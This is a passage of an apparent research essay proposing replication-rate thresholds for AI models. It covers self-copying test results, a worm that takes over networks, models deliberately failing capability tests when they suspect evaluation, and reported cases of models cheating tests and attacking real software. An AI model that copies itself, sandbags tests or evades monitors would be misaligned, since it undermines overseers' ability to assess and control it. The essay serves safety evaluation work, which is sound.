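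Palisade's results show that a few runs can determine whether a model crosses or clears a level. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B just crosses Level 2 with nine successes in 47 runs, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would do that well only 4% of the time. Its six successes in 94 runs at the third hop don't clear Level 3, because a model with a true rate of 10% would have six or fewer about 16% of the time. At the same success rate, clearing the level would take more than 200 runs. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was four runs short of clearing Level 2. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has the same number of weights, is also undecided after making four copies in 31 runs.

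Qwen3.6-27B is the most likely candidate for Level 3. It completed the chain across three continents, but one chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. If its success rate at the third hop were even half its first-hop rate of 33%, it would be above 10%. About 90 runs at that hop would probably be enough to tell whether it is.

Level 2 deliberately counts copies of a different model. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.6 could not qualify for any level through this kind of result, even though it installed a working copy of Qwen in 81% of its runs. The installed model must itself have reached Level 1, so installing a model too weak to copy anything doesn't count.

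The worm built by Guan and colleagues reaches Level 2 only if the results of its separate tests of break-in and full installation are combined. Together they give a success rate of about 30%, or 22% at the low end of the range for installation. This assumes that machines with graphics processors are no harder to take over than the rest. The shared pool of processors rules out Level 3, and because the test included no removals, there is no R to compare with the Level 4 threshold.

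In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.2 spread to devices that were open to anyone, which counts as access it already had. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv was among those who objected to the simplified set-up. It also reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Both reactions are reasonable for a Level 1 result. Adding a login to each device would be an easy way to find out whether GLM-5.2 belongs a level higher.

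### Objections to such a threshold

R depends on the world's defences as well as on the model. The same agent might have an R of 3 on a neglected network and 0.3 on a well-defended one, and a developer could fairly object to a worse result caused by other people's weak passwords. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the general point that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

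Using a fixed test network addresses most of this complaint. If the network stays the same, an increase in R from one model to the next comes from the model. The network will go out of date, so testers should run a few old models on each new version to see how much of any change in R comes from the network. For open-weight models, the network should reflect conditions in a bad month for defenders, since a newly published flaw can raise the R of a model that is already public.

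Waiting for R to exceed 1 in the wild would mean acting too late, because the population would already be growing by the time investigators had enough cases to estimate R. Harm also rises well before R reaches 1 if people keep launching copies. The average number of copies per launch rises from 1.25 at an R of 0.2 to ten at 0.9. A low value in a test network allows time to act only if developers test often, because a tenfold improvement between two tests would take a model from below the threshold to an R near 2.

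A low bar has the opposite fault, because it flags harmless copying. Level 1 would include nearly every capable coding model, including an assistant that sets up a second server for an engineer. But crossing Level 1 only triggers another test costing a few thousand dollars, and the engineer can carry on, whereas Anthropic's old threshold required stronger safeguards. The objection is more serious at Level 2. Security companies want agents that can break into machines to find weaknesses for their clients, and a model that is good at this work will probably cross the level. Level 2 therefore requires checks on the weights rather than a ban on the skill.

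A developer could also game a published test by training its model to refuse the test's prompts, which would lower the number of usable runs without removing the model's ability to replicate itself. Testers can publish the method, the number of runs and the values while keeping the target machines secret and replacing them regularly. The new machines can have recently published flaws, as Guan's three extra machines did, so that the model cannot have memorised them.

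The model under test may cheat too. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing system. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. For replication, testers should confirm each success themselves by switching off the parent and checking that the copy still answers.

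Keeping the targets secret helps little if the developer runs the test alone or only before a public release. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has a stake in this because it hopes to be one of those evaluators, but its point about timing is sound. According to 80,000 Hours, the transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union apply only once a company starts selling a model. A developer using these levels should apply them before its own staff start using the model as an agent.

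### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

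A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if the model's internal state represents the situation as a test and this affects a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that standard, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Setting a threshold requires that estimate, because a model that always notices a test but behaves the same anyway would cause no problem.

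Open-weight models may soon raise the same difficulty. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The Qwen and GLM models in the replication tests are Chinese.

A model can hide an ability by deliberately failing a capability test, but it can't make a working copy without the ability unless it cheats. Deliberate failure therefore casts doubt on clearances, but not on results that crossed a level. Suppose a model could replicate in half of its runs but failed deliberately whenever it suspected a test, which was 96% of the time. Its measured success rate would be 2%. In a test of 29 runs, it would have no successes more than half the time, which would clear it at a 10% level. In a test of 299 runs, the chance of no successes would be only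 about 0.2%. Longer tests help in this case, but a model that suspected every test could be cleared by a test of any length.

Testers can look for other signs of deliberate failure. In the Fudan data, success at replication rose with general ability, so a model that is excellent at system administration but never manages to start a copy is suspicious. Testers can also train a version of the model on the task and see whether its score rises sharply. If either check suggests the model may be failing deliberately, the level should stay undecided no matter how often the model has failed.

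Test awareness matters more for propensity, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will look safe in every test it recognizes. Testers can run the same situation with and without obvious signs of a test and compare how often the model tries to copy itself. This takes many runs when attempts are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attempt rates of 1% and 2%, testers would need about 2,300 runs of each kind.

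An unprompted attempt by a model to copy itself should count whether or not the model thought the network was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a security evaluation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

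### Whether replication needs its own threshold

METR defined autonomous replication in 2023 but has since given a separate threshold for it low priority. Its 2026 assessment of four AI companies covered rogue deployments as a whole, including spread between computers. 80,000 Hours describes findings that give several reasons for this choice.

Poor judgement, rather than copying, holds agents back, so a model could score 100% on a replication test and still get caught within days. A rogue deployment also doesn't require copying any weights.

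Testing only the model also leaves out opportunity, which METR considered alongside means and motive. The researcher METR placed inside Anthropic suspected that 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained in the company's monitoring. A replication score would not reveal those weaknesses or show who can access the model's weights. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. As far as 80,000 Hours knew, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no such protection.

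These are good reasons for a closed model in a company with alert staff, but they are much weaker for an open-weight model, because nobody monitors most of the machines it runs on and users don't need approval to access the weights.

Poor judgement also matters less to a replicator than to an agent hiding in one company, because a population can survive even if most of its copies fail, while a single mistake may be enough to defeat the hidden agent. Guan's worm took over most of its network even though more than half of its attempts failed. It faced no active defenders, but many networks outside AI companies are not well defended either.

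A replication test is also practical, because an outside team can repeat it on an open-weight model in a week, for a few thousand dollars, and compare the result with the last one. METR's conclusions, by contrast, rest on expert judgement and on access that the companies chose to grant. The test measures something narrower, but its result can trigger a decision without anyone first having to agree on how dangerous the model is overall.

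The case for a separate threshold is therefore strong for open-weight models and weak for closed ones. A closed model's replication score could be part of a wider assessment like METR's, alongside evidence on monitoring and access to weights. For an open-weight model, Levels 2 and 3 would be worth applying on their own, because no company's monitoring can make up for a wrong decision to release it.
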